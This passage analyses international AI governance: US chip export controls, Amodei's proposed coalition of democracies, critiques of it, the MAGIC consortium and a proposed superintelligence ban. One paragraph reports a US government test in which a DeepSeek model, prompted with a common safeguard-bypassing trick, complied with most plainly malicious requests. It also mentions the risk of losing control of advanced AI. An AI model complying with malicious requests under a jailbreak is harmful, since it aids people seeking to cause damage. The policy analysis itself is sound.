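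American export controls have large gaps. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent computers in Southeast Asia, because American law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use. Some use thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic estimates that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", so Chinese companies had stayed fairly close despite the controls.

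Anthropic competes with those companies and would gain from tighter controls, so someone else should check its figures. Anthropic also hopes that American AI will win customers around the world and that Chinese companies will have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. That would be good for American business whether or not it made a catastrophe less likely.

The United States alone decides the chip controls, and it can change them for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That payment doesn't make Chinese models safer. By June 2026 Amodei was supporting bills in Congress that would tighten the controls again. A Chinese company can't tell from this history what it would have to do to qualify to buy chips.

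On the other hand, the controls are much narrower than an embargo. They don't cut off food or medicine, so they probably do far less harm to civilians than the broad sanctions discussed earlier. But the harm could grow if AI leads to cures for common diseases, because a country without chips would need some other way to get those cures.

### Autocracy at home and danger abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, objects to sorting countries by how they are governed. A government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else, so the article proposes judging countries by whether they are aggressive. It argues that the United States is far more dangerous than China by that test, citing the invasions of Vietnam and Iraq, among other cases. It also argues that an alliance against China could create the hostility it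 was meant to guard against, because each side would see the other's precautions as preparations for attack.

The distinction is sound and supports admitting countries according to what they do. The ranking is less convincing. A country's past wars are only a rough guide to how it would use a new technology, and the magazine says little about China's conduct abroad. Anthropic claims that the Chinese government hacks foreign companies and governments and exports surveillance tools that help other autocrats stifle dissent. If these claims are right, repression in China is not purely domestic.

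Anthropic also insists that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, and that it doesn't want to harm the Chinese people. But a ban on chips denies them to a cancer researcher in Shanghai as well as to the security services. The members could reduce the harm by letting her use computers in a coalition country and checking what she runs. Chinese companies now get around the controls by using computers abroad, so the checks would have to be good.

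### A race that nobody can control

Amodei has called his alliance an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark considers the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argued that companies are much closer to building AI that outperforms people at almost everything than to knowing how to control it. If so, a democracy that won the race would lose control just as any other winner would, and the entente would hasten the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

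Anthropic replies that a race is dangerous when it is close. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months testing a model and still be a year ahead, but if its lead is only three months, the same pause puts it three months behind. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

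This is a reasonable argument for a lead, but a lead only helps if someone uses it to slow down. An American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, and keeping chips from China does not reduce that competition, so the coalition would need binding rules for its own members, which Amodei proposes. The argument also assumes six months of testing would be enough. If Tegmark is right that nobody knows how to control such systems, a lead of 18 months might only delay the disaster.

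Anthropic also claims that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected terms that would have preserved it even temporarily. The superpowers jointly drafted the NPT two decades later, when both had large arsenals and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. This is only one precedent, and a weaker party sometimes accepts terms in order to catch up. But when the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, the American lead was probably much smaller than the one Anthropic recommends.

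### Verification and legitimacy

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding safety tests but thinks Amodei has drawn the wrong lesson from the nuclear age. An engineered virus would kill people in member and non-member countries alike, so inspectors have to go wherever the dangers are, but a coalition of allies can inspect only its own members. Ryan points out that governments designed the NPT and the IAEA's inspections for rivals as well as allies.

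Ryan also doubts that outsiders would regard the coalition's rules as legitimate, because they would have had no part in writing them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor defences against cyberattacks, so they would suffer badly if something went wrong. Ryan would start a UN process on how to verify AI rules and give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards. Eventually a body could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems, with wider support than any single coalition would have.

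Amodei's defenders can say that his coalition is meant to grow and that somebody has to start. Ryan also recognises that biology and software are very hard to inspect. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and the talks collapsed. Ryan takes this as a reason to begin designing inspections early. The collapse is also evidence that wide membership alone doesn't produce inspections, since most of the world's countries had joined the treaty.

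The nuclear record supports Ryan on one point in particular. Inspectors learned about Iran's programme because Iran was a member. For AI, the equivalent would be knowing what runs in China's largest data centres. The coalition has no plan for finding this out before China joins, and the more it treats China as an adversary, the less likely China is to let inspectors in.

### Designs that include rivals

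Two other proposals would try to include rivals from the start. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop training models above a set amount of computing power, which cloud companies can measure because they already track their customers' use. The United States and China could lead the project together, but it would be open to all states and would share its discoveries, such as new medicines, with those that signed. States that refused to sign, or signed and broke the rules, would face export controls on chips.

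Hausenloy and colleagues admit that including every country conflicts with keeping the work secure, since each additional member could leak it. They suggest that all members take part in the moratorium while only a small, carefully screened group works on the most advanced systems. Most members would then lack the technology but share in its benefits. But whoever controlled the laboratory could dominate everyone else. Putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore, as has been proposed, would help, but Singapore could not stop a great power from seizing it.

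The other proposal is a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that rivals such as China and Russia would want to join once they understood that the technology would kill them too. A government might still gamble if it thought it had a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are far too optimistic, and that leaders would not knowingly destroy their own countries.

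They would enforce the ban with inspections and, as a last resort, military force. They cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran's later moves towards leaving the NPT make it look worse. Force is also a realistic threat only against weaker states, because nobody could safely bomb data centres in Russia or China. The ban therefore depends on the great powers joining willingly, and they will do so only if they accept its proponents' view of the danger, which many governments and experts do not share.

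The table compares these designs with the NPT and the present chip controls.

| Arrangement | What outsiders lose | Criterion | Who decides | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Much civilian nuclear trade | Refusing to join, or breaking the rules | Exporters; IAEA board; Security Council | Join as a non-nuclear state and accept inspections |
| US chip controls | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Mainly the buyer's country | The US government | A licence, or a change of policy in Washington |
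| Amodei's coalition | Chips, shared benefits and a voice in the rules | Failing the standards, or being an adversary | Probably the founding members | Meet the standards, including those on repression |
| MAGIC | Chips and shared discoveries | Refusing to sign, or breaking the rules | The states that have signed | Sign and comply |
| Ban on superintelligence | Possibly protection from attack | Trying to build it | The powers that enforce the ban | Stop building it |

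MAGIC and the ban exclude states for their conduct, which makes them fairer than a rule based on nationality or alliance. They are also less likely to happen soon, because both need agreement between the United States and China, while Washington can restrict chips by itself.

### Countries without advanced AI

Most countries neither build the most powerful AI nor write the rules for it. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites a 2024 estimate, by a UN body for which Chesterman was a researcher, that only the seven rich countries of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred others were party to none. Chesterman is wary of writers who discuss what "we" should do about AI, because the word hides who has power. States control markets and chips, but a few private companies decide what to build and when to release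 it.

Those hundred countries had no seat because others negotiated in small groups, so no one had to vote to exclude them. The effect on them is much the same as deliberate exclusion, except that they have no decision to appeal against. The United Nations could offer them a seat, but Chesterman recalls that when its members discussed AI at a 2024 summit, they had little interest in an ambitious new institution and very little money for one.

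Developing countries may have more influence than this suggests. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore could help determine whether dangerous AI gets built, for several reasons:

- They may have supercomputers or data centres powerful enough to train it. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
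- Companies may hire people there to rate a model's answers, which is one way of training it.
- Developers there can take a powerful model that someone else has published and modify it.
- They have often shaped international rules. On medicines, for instance, they promoted the view that public health should come before patents.

The first reason has become stronger since 2023, because Chinese companies now rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Abungu and colleagues also suggest that if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their growth, they might oppose safety rules, much as some opposed limits on fossil fuels. People left out of the benefits would have particular reason to take this view.

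Suppose Calder, the poor country in the earlier example, has a large data centre, and a Norvian company pays $100 million a year to train models there. The members of an AI coalition ask Calder to inspect the company's work and to stop hosting the company if it refuses safety tests. If Calder has no say in the tests and no access to the members' own AI, it has a strong reason to keep taking the money. The members could threaten to stop Calder's supply of chips, but the company might then move to another equally poor country. The members would be safer if they replaced part of Calder's lost income, let its hospitals use their models, and gave it a vote on which tests to require.
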